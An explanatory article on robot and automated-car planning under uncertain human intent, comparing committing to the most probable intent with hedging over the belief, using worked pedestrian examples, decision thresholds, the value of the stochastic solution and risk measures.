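# Hedging versus committing to the most likely intent when planning against other agents with uncertain goals

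## Intents, beliefs and the two ways to plan on them

Robots, automated cars and other machines that move among people have to choose their movements without knowing what those people want. Planning under uncertain intent, a part of robotics and decision theory, deals with this problem. The planner needs an estimate of the other agent's goal and a rule that turns the estimate into a movement. One common rule is to plan for the most probable goal as if it were certain. Another is to look for the plan with the best average result across several goals, weighted by probability.

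*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) compares planners in a scene where a car approaches a pedestrian in the middle of the road. The pedestrian has been walking to the right but has just looked back and may return to the left. If they keep going right, the car only needs to slow a little and pass behind them on the left, but if they turn around, it has to brake and pass on the right.

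The car is the ego agent, the agent whose planner an engineer is designing or judging. The pedestrian's intent, θ, is the unknown goal or cost function that drives their behaviour, and here it is either left or right. The belief b(θ) is the car's current probability for each intent, for instance b(right) = 0.7 and b(left) = 0.3. A plan u is a sequence of steering and speed commands over a fixed future period, called the horizon. The cost J(u, θ) measures how badly plan u turns out if the true intent is θ.

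*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical objective for a car to minimize at an intersection. Over a horizon of 15 steps, it adds up the squared distance to the car's destination, a tenth of the squared control effort, and a penalty of 400 times the cube of any shortfall below a minimum distance from the other car. The other driver's intent affects the objective through the penalty, because it determines where the other car will be.

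Both kinds of planner usually replan. The car in the pedestrian scene plans five seconds ahead, in 25 steps of 0.2 seconds. It carries out the first step, observes the pedestrian again, updates its belief and computes a new plan. The car therefore follows each plan made for the wrong intent for only 0.2 seconds, although the next plan must start from the speed and position it has reached by then.

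### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule turns an old belief and a new observation x into a new belief b′:

b′(θ) = p(x | θ) · b(θ) / Σ p(x | φ) · b(φ)

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible intent φ and makes the new probabilities add up to one. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of seeing x if the intent is θ. To compute it, the car must predict what the pedestrian would do under each intent. Peters and colleagues centre a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution on each predicted position, so the closer an observation is to an intent's predicted position, the more it supports that intent.

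Suppose the car predicts that the pedestrian will move 0.2 metres during the next step, to the right if the intent is "right" and to the left if it is "left". The Gaussian has a standard deviation σ of 0.3 metres. The car then sees the pedestrian move 0.05 metres to the left, which is 0.25 metres from the "right" prediction and 0.15 metres from the "left" one. Leaving out a constant that cancels, the likelihoods are exp(−0.25² / (2 × 0.3²)) = 0.71 for "right" and exp(−0.15² / (2 × 0.3²)) = 0.88 for "left".

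| Intent | Old belief | Likelihood | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Left | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The small step to the left has moved the belief slightly towards left, but the size of the shift depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.1 metres, the same observation would raise b(left) from 0.30 to 0.76. In the pedestrian study, σ² represents how closely people keep to the predicted movement, and the simulations cover five values of it. If a designer sets σ² too low, weak evidence pushes the belief to near-certainty. Neither planning rule can correct this, because both take the belief as given.

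The formula also treats the intent as fixed. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the more general update for a hidden state that can change. In its example, a robot is in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the robot is equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and then it does not see the goal. The belief over the four cells goes from (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33) to (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). The calculation first shifts probability between cells to account for the move, then applies Bayes' rule to the observation. An update for intents normally leaves out the shift. If pedestrians do change their minds, the designer has to restore it by including a probability of switching from one intent to the other at each step.

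Many intents take a continuous range of values. In the intersection study, θ is the other car's destination, a point in the plane. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) let θ stand for a driver's habits, such as desired speed, preferred gap and politeness when changing lanes. The sum in Bayes' rule then becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the planner works with samples. Sunberg and Kochenderfer keep up to 5,000 weighted samples of θ for each nearby car. Jain and colleagues train a neural network that draws 1,000 samples of the other driver's destination in about 7 milliseconds, then group the samples into two clusters so that the planner again has a short list of intents.

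### Committing and hedging

A committing planner first picks the intent with the highest probability, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, and then finds the cheapest plan for that intent alone:

θ_MAP = the θ that maximises b(θ)

u_commit = the u that minimises J(u, θ_MAP)

In the worked example, b(right) is 0.65, so the car plans to pass on the left at close to its normal speed. It would compute the same plan at 0.51 or 0.99. Engineers use the term certainty equivalence for planning on a point estimate as if it were known to be true.

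A hedging planner keeps the whole belief and minimises the average cost:

u_hedge = the u that minimises Σ b(θ) · J(u, θ)

For each candidate plan, the hedging planner works out the cost if the pedestrian goes right and the cost if they go left, multiplies these by 0.65 and 0.35, and adds them. It then chooses the plan with the lowest total. In this scene that will often be a plan to slow down, which is tolerable whichever way the pedestrian goes, though not the best plan for either case. The planner averages the costs of each plan, not the plans themselves. Averaging a plan that passes on the left with one that passes on the right would produce a plan that drives straight at the pedestrian, which has a very high average cost.

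The two rules agree when the belief puts all its weight on one intent, because the sum then has a single term. Otherwise, how they differ depends partly on whether collision avoidance is modelled as a penalty or a hard constraint. The intersection cost penalises coming too close, so an intent with a probability of 1% contributes 1% of its penalty to the total. Peters and colleagues instead use a hard constraint, which a plan that does not branch must satisfy under every intent whose probability is above zero. An unlikely intent then blocks its side of the road as completely as a likely one. With the belief split evenly, their car brakes sharply because both sides count as blocked. When a hedging planner seems too cautious, it is therefore worth checking whether the averaging or the constraints are the cause.

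### Three point estimates

A planner described as using "certainty equivalence" could be using any of three estimates, and the worked example gives a different answer for each.

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the intent that makes the observation most probable, regardless of what the car believed beforehand. The last movement had a likelihood of 0.88 under left and 0.71 under right, so the MLE from that movement is left.

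The MAP estimate also depends on the earlier belief. The product of likelihood and earlier belief is larger for right than for left, so the MAP estimate is right. It would take four such movements in a row to change the estimate to left.

The mean is the average of the possible values of θ, weighted by the belief. If the pedestrian's two possible destinations are kerbs 3 metres to either side of the centre line, the mean destination is 0.65 × 3 − 0.35 × 3, or 0.9 metres right of centre, which is in the roadway, where nobody intends to go. The mean is sensible for intents that vary by degree, such as a driver's desired speed. Sunberg and Kochenderfer give timid drivers a desired speed of 27.8 metres per second and aggressive ones 38.9, and a driver halfway between the two is ordinary. Their certainty-equivalent planner plans on the mean, which is a reasonable summary of these drivers but would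 be a poor summary of a choice between left and right.

The MLE and the MAP estimate coincide when the prior, the belief before any observations, is uniform. Jain and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood amounts to a point estimate of the posterior under that assumption. The MLE is unreliable before the other agent has done anything informative. For example, while a car is still approaching an intersection, its movement fits going straight and turning left about equally well. The likelihood is then almost flat, and maximizing it can return an essentially arbitrary destination. A MAP estimate can at least use the prior, if one intent is more common than the other.

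Some papers call the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). Peters and colleagues describe certainty-equivalent methods as performing maximum likelihood estimation, but their own baseline takes the most probable hypothesis under the current belief, which is the MAP estimate. This doesn't affect their results, because every simulation starts from a uniform belief and the two estimates then agree as long as the likelihood covers the whole history. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) likewise uses "maximum likelihood" for the state with the highest probability under the belief. The distinction matters when comparing planners. If a hedging planner with a good prior beats a planner that uses the MLE, part of the gain may come from the prior rather than from hedging, so a fair test gives both planners the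 same belief.

### From lost robots to other drivers

In the 1990s researchers applied both rules to robots that did not know where they were. Kaelbling and colleagues, who took their techniques from operations research, describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. They wrote that acting on the most probable location might be good enough in some cases but is "not sufficient in general", because a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark first. Their framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model in which an agent's actions change a state that the agent sees only through noisy observations. An exact solution covers every belief the agent might come to hold, which takes so much computation that the exact algorithm in their 1998 paper became impractical beyond about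 15 states and 15 possible observations.

Robot builders needed methods that took less computation. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed the rule now called QMDP. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996), in *Acting Uncertainty*, compared several heuristic control strategies in simulation and on a real robot. Later surveys, including *Olfactory search* (2024), on finding the source of a smell, describe QMDP alongside two simpler rules. All three rules start from the solution of an easier problem in which the agent can see the state. That solution gives the value of each action in each state, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards.

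- The most-likely-state rule takes the best action for the most probable state. It is the committing planner under another name.
- The voting rule lets each state vote for its own best action, with the state's probability as the weight of its vote.
- QMDP averages the value of each action over all the states, weighted by the belief, and takes the action with the best average.

With three intents, the rules can lead to three different actions. Suppose the pedestrian may also stop in the left half of the road, and the costs are as follows.

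| Intent | Probability | Pass on the left | Pass on the right | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on to the right | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Turn back to the left | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Stop in the left half | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The most-likely-state rule passes on the left, because walking on is the most probable intent. Voting passes on the right, by 0.6 to 0.4. QMDP brakes, because braking has an average penalty of 3, compared with 6 and 4 for the other two actions. Braking gets no votes because it isn't the best action under any intent, and voting ignores the fact that it is second best under every intent, with a low penalty. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021) calls QMDP the more refined rule because it uses the values of the actions and not just their ranking.

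The rules for planning with an uncertain robot location also apply when another driver's intent is uncertain. Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat the habits of every nearby driver as a hidden part of the state, alongside the positions and speeds that the car can see. The one new difficulty is that drivers, unlike a corridor, respond to what the car does.

QMDP hedges, but not in quite the same way as the planner that minimises Σ b(θ) · J(u, θ) over a whole plan. Write the plan as a first command u₁ and the remaining commands u₂ to uₙ. The two rules are then:

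Fixed plan: minimise over u₁, …, uₙ the sum Σ b(θ) · J(u₁, …, uₙ, θ)

QMDP: minimise over u₁ the sum Σ b(θ) · [the minimum over u₂, …, uₙ of J(u₁, …, uₙ, θ)]

The fixed plan uses the same commands whatever the intent, as if the car would learn nothing more for five seconds. QMDP allows a different continuation for each intent from the second step on, as if the car would know the intent after a fifth of a second. Because QMDP takes the minimum separately for each intent, it never predicts a higher cost than the fixed plan does, and its prediction is too low whenever the uncertainty lasts. It also gives no value to gathering information, such as by edging forward to find out whether the other driver will yield, because it assumes the intent will become known anyway. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) accordingly describes QMDP as poorly suited to tasks that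 depend on gathering information, though far less computationally demanding than a full solution. A contingency plan, with one shared first stretch and a separate continuation for each intent, assumes that the intent becomes known at some time between these two extremes.

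## Working out whether hedging pays

For any given belief, the average cost of the hedging planner's choice is no higher than that of the committing planner's. This is because the hedging planner picks the candidate with the lowest average cost, and the committing planner's plan is one of the candidates. The result holds for any costs and any number of intents, provided that each intent occurs as often as the belief predicts and that J gives the true cost of starting on each plan.

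The two planners often choose the same action, and then hedging has no benefit. They do so for every belief if a correct guess has a loss of 0, every wrong guess has the same loss K, and the agent's only options are to act on one guess or another. If b(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to intent θ, acting on θ then has an expected loss of K · (1 − b(θ)), which is lowest for the most probable intent.

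Statisticians call this pattern 0–1 loss. According to *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014), the best estimate under 0–1 loss is the mode, the most probable value, while the median is best if the loss grows in proportion to the error, and the mean is best if it grows with the square of the error.

The case for the mode is weaker when intents take a continuous range of values, such as a driver's destination. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) notes that the MAP estimate then usually doesn't correspond to any single loss function. Counting a guess as correct if it falls within a small tolerance, and then shrinking that tolerance towards zero, does not always solve the problem. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) constructs a belief whose only highest point is at 0, but for which the best guesses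 never settle within half a unit of 0 as the tolerance shrinks. A planner that commits to the highest point of a continuous belief may therefore be choosing a narrow spike that contains little of the probability.

### The pedestrian cost table

The car in the pedestrian scene can slow down instead of guessing. Suppose the penalty is 0 for passing on the correct side and 100 for passing on the wrong side, while slowing has a penalty of 10 whatever the pedestrian does. Let p be b(right).

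| Action | Pedestrian goes right | Pedestrian turns back left | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0 | 100 | 100 × (1 − p) |
| Pass on the right | 100 | 0 | 100 × p |
| Slow down | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At p = 0.55, the committing planner passes on the left and loses 45 on average, while the hedging planner slows and loses 10. At p = 0.95, passing on the left loses only 5 on average, so both planners pass. The hedging planner switches from slowing to passing at p = 0.9, where the average loss from passing, 100 × (1 − p), equals the 10 lost by slowing. By symmetry, it slows whenever the more likely intent has a probability below 0.9.

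If slowing is not an option, the hedging planner compares 100 × (1 − p) with 100 × p and passes on the left whenever p is above 0.5, just as the committing planner does. Hedging therefore has an advantage in this table only because the planner can slow down.

The same threshold appears in the theory of classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) calls it Chow's rule. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should answer only when the probability of the leading class is above 1 − c. For the car, the loss from slowing is a tenth of the loss from a wrong pass, so c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. If the loss from slowing were 50 or more, slowing would never be worth choosing, since a guess at even odds has an expected loss of 50. If the loss from a wrong pass were 1,000, the car would slow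 until it was 99% sure.

These thresholds depend only on how the costs compare. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that multiplying every entry in a cost table by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, leaves the best decisions unchanged. A designer therefore has to decide how many unnecessary slowdowns are as bad as one wrong pass, but doesn't have to assign a collision an absolute cost.

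Whether the car should slow down depends on how far it is from the pedestrian. A cost of 100 assumes the car can no longer correct a wrong guess. A car that is 50 metres away and replans every 0.2 seconds can start moving to the left, see the pedestrian turn, and change course. If that correction costs 2 and slowing costs 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5, and slowing is never better than committing to the most likely intent. As the car gets closer, the cost of a wrong guess rises, and so does the threshold.

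A hedging planner that seeks one fixed plan leaves out such corrections, so it overestimates the cost of passing and may slow down too early. It can then do worse on the road than a committing planner, even with a perfect belief. This doesn't contradict the expected-cost argument, because the J that the planner minimises is no longer the true cost of starting on a plan. Contingency plans are meant to correct this error.

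### When one mistake is worse than the other

Hedging can also be worthwhile without a cautious third action if the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose slowing is again removed from the table and there is a wide verge on the right. If the car wrongly passes on the right, it can swerve onto the verge at a cost of 20, while wrongly passing on the left still costs 100.

The expected loss is now 100 × (1 − p) for passing on the left and 20 × p for passing on the right. The two are equal at p = 100/120, so the switching point moves from 0.5 to about 0.83. At p = 0.7, the committing planner passes on the left because the pedestrian will probably go right, and its expected loss is 30. The hedging planner acts as if the less probable intent were true and passes on the right, because a mistake there loses 20 rather than 100. Its expected loss is 14.

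Elkan gives the general formula for two classes and two actions. Let A be the extra cost of wrongly acting on the first class, and B the extra cost of wrongly acting on the second. The agent should act on the first class when its probability is at least

p* = A / (A + B)

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the rule always agrees with the MAP estimate only in that case. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. Refusing the transaction gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses it $20 in goodwill if it is legitimate. Approving it earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 transaction once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, whereas a planner that commits to the most likely case would approve it even at 49%.

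### When acting on a point estimate is exactly right

In one well-known class of problems, an agent loses nothing by treating an estimate as certain. Herbert Simon proved a version of this result in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, proved that under some conditions the best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity equaled its mean. A replanning agent carries out only the first action of each plan.

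Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, state the conditions:

- The cost is quadratic in the states and the commands.
- The dynamics are linear, so each new state is a weighted sum of the old state, the command and the noise.
- The noise is Gaussian.

In their set-up the uncertain quantity also evolves independently of what the agent does, unlike a driver who reacts to the car. The agent can therefore solve the problem as if it knew the future, then replace the unknown values with its best forecasts. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture with code, checks this on a small example by raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3. The expected cost rises with the noise, but the rule for choosing commands doesn't change.

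A short calculation in *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of course notes, shows why the mean is the right estimate. Suppose an agent picks a position a, and its cost is the squared distance to an unknown position W. Then

average of (a − W)² = (a − mean of W)² + variance of W

The agent can't change the variance, so it should get as close to the mean as it can. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting for a person who will walk to a kerb 3 metres to the right with probability 0.65, or to one 3 metres to the left with probability 0.35. The mean is 0.9 metres to the right. If the robot waits there, its average squared distance from the person is 8.19. If it waits at the right-hand kerb, the most probable destination, the average is 0.35 × 6², or 12.6.

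The theorem justifies planning on the mean but not on the mode, so it doesn't cover the certainty-equivalent baseline of Peters and colleagues, which uses the mode. The two estimates are easy to confuse because they coincide when the belief is Gaussian, but they differ when the belief is split between left and right.

Avoiding a pedestrian also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A collision penalty is high close to the person and zero beyond a safe distance, which is nearly the reverse of a squared-distance penalty. So the point between the two destinations is a good compromise for the delivery robot but not for a car.

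The notes also state that when the cost is the distance to W instead of its square, planning on the mean costs at most three times the optimum. An example that comes close to this limit is an agent that must choose between positions −1 and +1. If W is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01, the mean is 0. Both positions are equally close to the mean, so an agent that plans on it can't tell them apart, even though choosing −1 costs 1 on average and choosing +1 costs 2.96. The mode gives the right answer here, so neither estimate is safe for every cost function. A hedging planner gets both this case and the robot's right because it compares the expected cost of each choice.

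### The value of the stochastic solution

Operations researchers have a standard measure of what hedging saves. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution*, defined it as the potential benefit of solving the full problem with its probabilities, compared with solving a simpler one in which averages replace the uncertain quantities. In the notation used here:

VSS = Σ b(θ) · J(u_point, θ) − Σ b(θ) · J(u_hedge, θ)

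The plan u_point is the best plan for one reference case. That case is usually the mean, but *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, a set of lecture notes on two-stage planning, allows it to be any single scenario. Using u_commit as u_point gives the saving from hedging over committing. A published VSS almost always compares hedging with planning on the mean, so you can infer little from it about how a MAP planner would have done.

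A second measure, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), is the hedging planner's average cost minus the average cost of an agent that always knows the intent before acting. In the original pedestrian table, the informed agent always passes on the correct side, so its cost is zero.

| Probability of the leading intent | Committing planner | Hedging planner | VSS, against the MAP plan | EVPI |
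|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 35 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When the most likely intent has a probability of 0.55, changing the planner saves more than three times as much as finding out the intent. At 0.90, a better planner saves nothing, but a better sensor or slightly longer observation could still save up to 10.

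How much hedging saves over a journey depends on how often the car holds each belief. If the leading probability were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, hedging would save 16 per decision on average. If that probability were above 0.9 in 95% of decisions and spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 in the rest, hedging would save only 1 per decision on average. A log of the car's actual beliefs is therefore more useful for choosing between the planners than one striking scene.

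The VSS varies widely in other fields. In the textbook problem in the lecture notes, a farmer must divide land between crops before knowing whether yields will be normal, 20% lower or 20% higher. Planning for the normal year gives an average profit of $107,240, and hedging raises it by $1,150. *Charging station location planning for electric trucks under demand and grid uncertainty* (2026) finds a VSS below 1% for its smallest test problems, so planning on the averages loses almost nothing in those cases.

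At the other extreme, *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) compares a flood-protection plan based on the average flood depth at each site with one that accounts for each possible flood. The VSS is $210 million with a protection budget of $50 million, and $755 million with a budget of $600 million. At the larger budget, the hedged plan leaves an expected cost of only about $10 million. The VSS is probably so large because averaging turns several floods, each deep in a different place, into one that is fairly shallow everywhere, much like averaging a pedestrian's two destinations.

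A large VSS can also be an artefact of the cost function. *Predictive and prescriptive analytics for multi-site modelling* (2023) warns that a plan made for one case often has an infinite expected cost if the model uses hard constraints, and that with soft constraints, a high enough penalty can make the plan look arbitrarily bad. In the pedestrian table, raising the cost of a wrong pass from 100 to 1,000 increases the VSS at p = 0.65 from 25 to 340, even though the pedestrian's behaviour is unchanged. Anyone quoting a VSS should state the penalty and show the VSS at half and double that penalty. According to the lecture notes, the test should ideally use different scenarios from those used to make the plan.

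### If the belief is wrong

The expected-cost argument assumes that beliefs about intent are correct, and they often aren't. In *RACP*, a study of planning for automated cars, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) warn that prediction models usually produce poor probabilities and that relying entirely on those probabilities could cause collisions.

Suppose b(right) is 0.95, but pedestrians in scenes like this one go right only 70% of the time. Both planners pass on the left, at a true average cost of 30, when slowing would have cost 10. If instead b(right) is 0.70 and the true frequency is 95%, the hedging planner slows at a cost of 10, and the committing planner does better by passing at an average cost of 5.

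A committing planner only needs the belief to rank the intents correctly, which is an advantage when the probabilities are unreliable. A hedging planner needs more than a ranking, but it doesn't need exact probabilities. In the pedestrian table, the belief only has to put the probability on the correct side of 0.9, so an error that turns 0.92 into 0.99 doesn't change the planner's choice. When the two planners disagree in that table, the hedging planner slows, which is at most 10 worse than passing, whereas passing can be 90 worse than slowing.

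If the probabilities are consistently wrong, the designer can move the threshold. Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1 because they treat pieces of evidence as independent when they aren't. They still usually rank cases in the right order. Elkan advises using the threshold that works best on real data instead of the theoretical one. The same problem can affect a car that multiplies in a new likelihood every 0.2 seconds, because one pedestrian's successive movements are far from independent. If a stated 0.97 turns out to mean 0.9 in practice, a car meant to slow below 0.9 should slow whenever its stated probability is below 0.97. To find this out, the designer needs a calibration test, which compares stated probabilities with how often each intent occurred.

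The designer can also build the distrust into the planner. Hansen and Sargent describe an agent that considers a set of models close to its best one and plans for the worst of them. In linear-quadratic problems this agent can still optimise first and forecast second, but its forecasts use probabilities shifted towards pessimism. In the pedestrian table, a car that allows for an error of 0.05 in its belief treats a p of 0.93 as 0.88 when it considers passing on the left. Passing then has an expected loss of 12, so the car slows. The threshold for passing has moved from 0.90 to 0.95.

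### If the average hides a catastrophe

At p = 0.95 both planners pass on the left, and 5% of the time they are on the wrong side. Averaging treats a 5% chance of losing 100 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 5, so the average may look acceptable even when a single loss of 100 is not.

The most cautious alternative is the worst-case or minimax rule, which picks the plan with the smallest maximum cost over the intents:

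u_worst = the u that minimises the largest J(u, θ) over all θ

The worst case is 100 for passing on either side and 10 for slowing, so the car always slows, even if the chance of the pedestrian turning back is one in a million, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. In overtaking simulations by Mustafa and colleagues, a planner that looked for one path safe against every predicted movement of the other car, however unlikely, had no collisions but failed to complete the manoeuvre. In busy traffic, almost every path conflicts with some possible movement of another road user, so a worst-case planner may stop.

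Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share τ of outcomes, where the designer chooses τ. It therefore lies between the average and the worst case. PyPSA, a software package for planning energy systems, minimises expected cost by default and offers CVaR for users who want to give extreme outcomes more weight.

Take τ as 10% and p as 0.95. Passing on the left goes wrong in 5% of cases, which make up half of the worst 10%. Its CVaR is therefore 50, against 10 for slowing, and the car slows. For this table, the threshold works out as 1 − 0.1 × τ:

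| Share of outcomes considered, τ | The car passes when the leading intent is above |
|---|---|
| 100% (the plain average) | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.999 |

As τ approaches zero, the rule turns into the worst-case rule. But a planner that uses the plain average would also reach the threshold of 0.99 if the penalty for a wrong pass were 1,000 instead of 100. In a table this simple, a tail-risk rule has the same effect as a larger penalty on the bad outcome. If a hedging planner takes risks that its designer finds unacceptable, the first thing to check is therefore whether the collision penalty is too low. When outcomes range from a late brake to a serious crash and the designer cares about the bad end of the range as a whole, CVaR captures that concern more directly than a larger penalty can.

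A third approach is to set a limit on risk. Mustafa and colleagues define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. Their planner rejects any plan whose risk exceeds 0.05 at any step, then chooses the remaining plan with the lowest average cost. If no plan meets the limit, it takes the least risky one the car can physically follow. A large enough saving in time can outweigh a penalty but not a limit, so a limit is better suited to serious injuries, while the average is adequate for delay and discomfort.

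### If hedging takes too long to compute

A committing planner solves one planning problem per step, while a hedging planner has to judge every candidate plan against every intent. With several other agents, it has to consider every combination of their intents. Three drivers with three intents each give 27 combinations, and five give 243. In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025), the planner needs a separate copy of the optimisation constraints for each combination. The extra computation may delay a hedged plan so much that a cruder plan delivered on time would be better.

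The actual increase in computing time depends on the method. Mustafa and colleagues' planner, which generates and scores many candidate paths, took an average of 135 milliseconds with one other agent and 204 with three. That is an increase of about half, although the number of combinations grows at least fourfold. The 204 milliseconds is slightly longer than the 0.2-second step of their plans, though the planner ran in Python without parallel processing. Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave each of their planners 1,000 search iterations per step. Their QMDP planner samples drivers' habits from the belief during the search instead of using the mean, so this kind of hedging needs few extra calculations.

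A designer can also leave out combinations that hardly affect the average cost. Dropping one with a probability of 0.001 and a cost of 100 changes a plan's average by only 0.1. If its cost is 10,000, the change is 10, which equals the cost of slowing down in the pedestrian table. The planner should therefore drop the combinations whose probability multiplied by possible cost is lowest. Ranking them by probability alone would remove the rare disasters first, and keeping only the most probable combination would be the same as committing to it.

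Birge introduced the VSS with this trade-off in mind. The full stochastic problem was so complex that practitioners in industry rarely used it, so the 1982 paper gives ways to bound the VSS by solving smaller problems. For a car, the equivalent is to record a few hundred typical scenes, solve them offline with both planners, and check whether the saving justifies the extra milliseconds of computation.

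## What each planner does when the posterior is near even

A posterior is near even when two or more intents have almost the same probability. In the pedestrian table, hedging saved most at a probability of 0.55, the closest to even of the beliefs compared. The two planners also differ most from one time step to the next when the posterior is near even, because a little new evidence can change which intent is most likely.

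### Two goals on a line

Suppose another agent's goal θ is either −1 or +1 on a line, and p is the probability that it is +1. The ego agent chooses a position u, and its cost is the squared distance to the goal, (u − θ)². A robot that has to meet someone at one of two doors faces roughly this problem.

The committing planner goes to +1 if p is above 0.5 and to −1 if it is below. The hedging planner minimises p(u − 1)² + (1 − p)(u + 1)², and setting the derivative to zero gives u = 2p − 1, the mean of the two goals. The average costs are:

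Committing: 4 · min(p, 1 − p)

Hedging: 4p(1 − p)

At even odds, the committing planner's cost is 2 and the hedging planner's is 1. The gap narrows quickly as one intent becomes more likely, and at p = 0.9 the costs are 0.40 and 0.36.

Now suppose three successive observations leave the belief at 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53.

| Probability of +1 | Committing planner's command | Hedging planner's command |
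|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | +1 | +0.04 |
| 0.48 | −1 | −0.04 |
| 0.53 | +1 | +0.06 |

The committing planner reverses twice, by the full distance between the goals, while the hedging planner's command never moves by more than 0.10. Very little evidence can cause these reversals. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, where the car predicts a step of 0.2 metres to one side or the other and σ is 0.3 metres, a movement of 3.6 centimetres to the left lowers b(right) from 0.52 to 0.48. A movement of 4.5 centimetres to the right then raises b(right) to 0.53.

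The committing baseline of Peters and colleagues picks the most probable intent again every 0.2 seconds, so it could in principle reverse five times a second. Planners that draw an intent at random from the belief are even less steady. *IntentVLA* (2026) calculates how often the drawn intent changes for learned robot-arm controllers, which produce a short run of actions at a time. If a controller draws each run independently from M equally likely intents, two successive runs follow different intents with probability 1 − 1/M. These are the arm's own intents, but the same arithmetic applies to drawing another agent's intent. With two equally likely intents, half of all replans reverse the command. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, 18% still do, although a planner that took the most probable intent would have stopped reversing. In the robot-arm study, successive runs agreed more often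 when the controller could use its recent camera images.

### When the hedging planner jumps too

The hedging planner is steady on the line because the penalty is the squared distance, which penalises a large miss so heavily that the middle is a good compromise. Many tasks have a different penalty. A robot handing over a parcel has to be within arm's reach, and if it isn't, another metre hardly matters.

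Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and fades with distance as a Gaussian of width s. The hedging planner then maximises

p · exp(−(u − 1)² / (2s²)) + (1 − p) · exp(−(u + 1)² / (2s²))

Each term is a bell curve centred on its goal, concave within a distance s of the goal and convex further out. The midpoint is a distance of 1 from each goal. If s is above 1, both curves are concave at the midpoint, and it is the best position at even odds. If s is below 1, both curves are convex there, and the total reward has a dip with a peak on either side. The peaks are equally high at p = 0.5, so the best action switches sides as p passes that value.

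Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

u = tanh(u/s² + ½ · log(p / (1 − p)))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When s is very large, the first term disappears and the answer is 2p − 1 again. For smaller widths, the three beliefs give these commands:

| Width s | p = 0.52 | p = 0.48 | p = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 1.1 | +0.21 | −0.21 | +0.29 |
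| 0.8 | +0.89 | −0.89 | +0.90 |

At a width of 1.1, the command changes continuously with the belief, but the planner can still be unsteady, because the command moves by 0.42 when the belief moves by 0.04.

At a width of 0.8, hedging also gains almost nothing. The best position at even odds has an average reward of 0.526, compared with 0.522 for going straight to one goal and 0.458 for waiting in the middle. At a width of 2, the reward is 0.88 for waiting in the middle and 0.80 for going straight to one goal.

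The pedestrian table also has a jump, because the car can only pass or slow. Hedging moves the jump from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9, so successive beliefs of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.92 make the hedging planner pass, slow and pass again. Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) found in *Hedging Your Bets* that people's reaching movements show both patterns, shifting gradually between close targets and abruptly between distant ones.

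Squared distance gives smooth commands, but it is an unbounded loss. Smith (1977), in the thesis *Problems in Bayesian Statistics Relating to Discontinuous Phenomena, Catastrophe Theory, and Forecasting*, argued against such losses because they let remote possibilities dominate the decision. On the line, a third possible goal at 1,000 with a probability of 0.001 would move the mean by 1, the whole distance from the midpoint to a goal. Smith also wanted the jumps that squared error smooths out, because the thesis was about forecasts that could change abruptly when the process behind the data changed.

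### Waiting in the middle, then choosing

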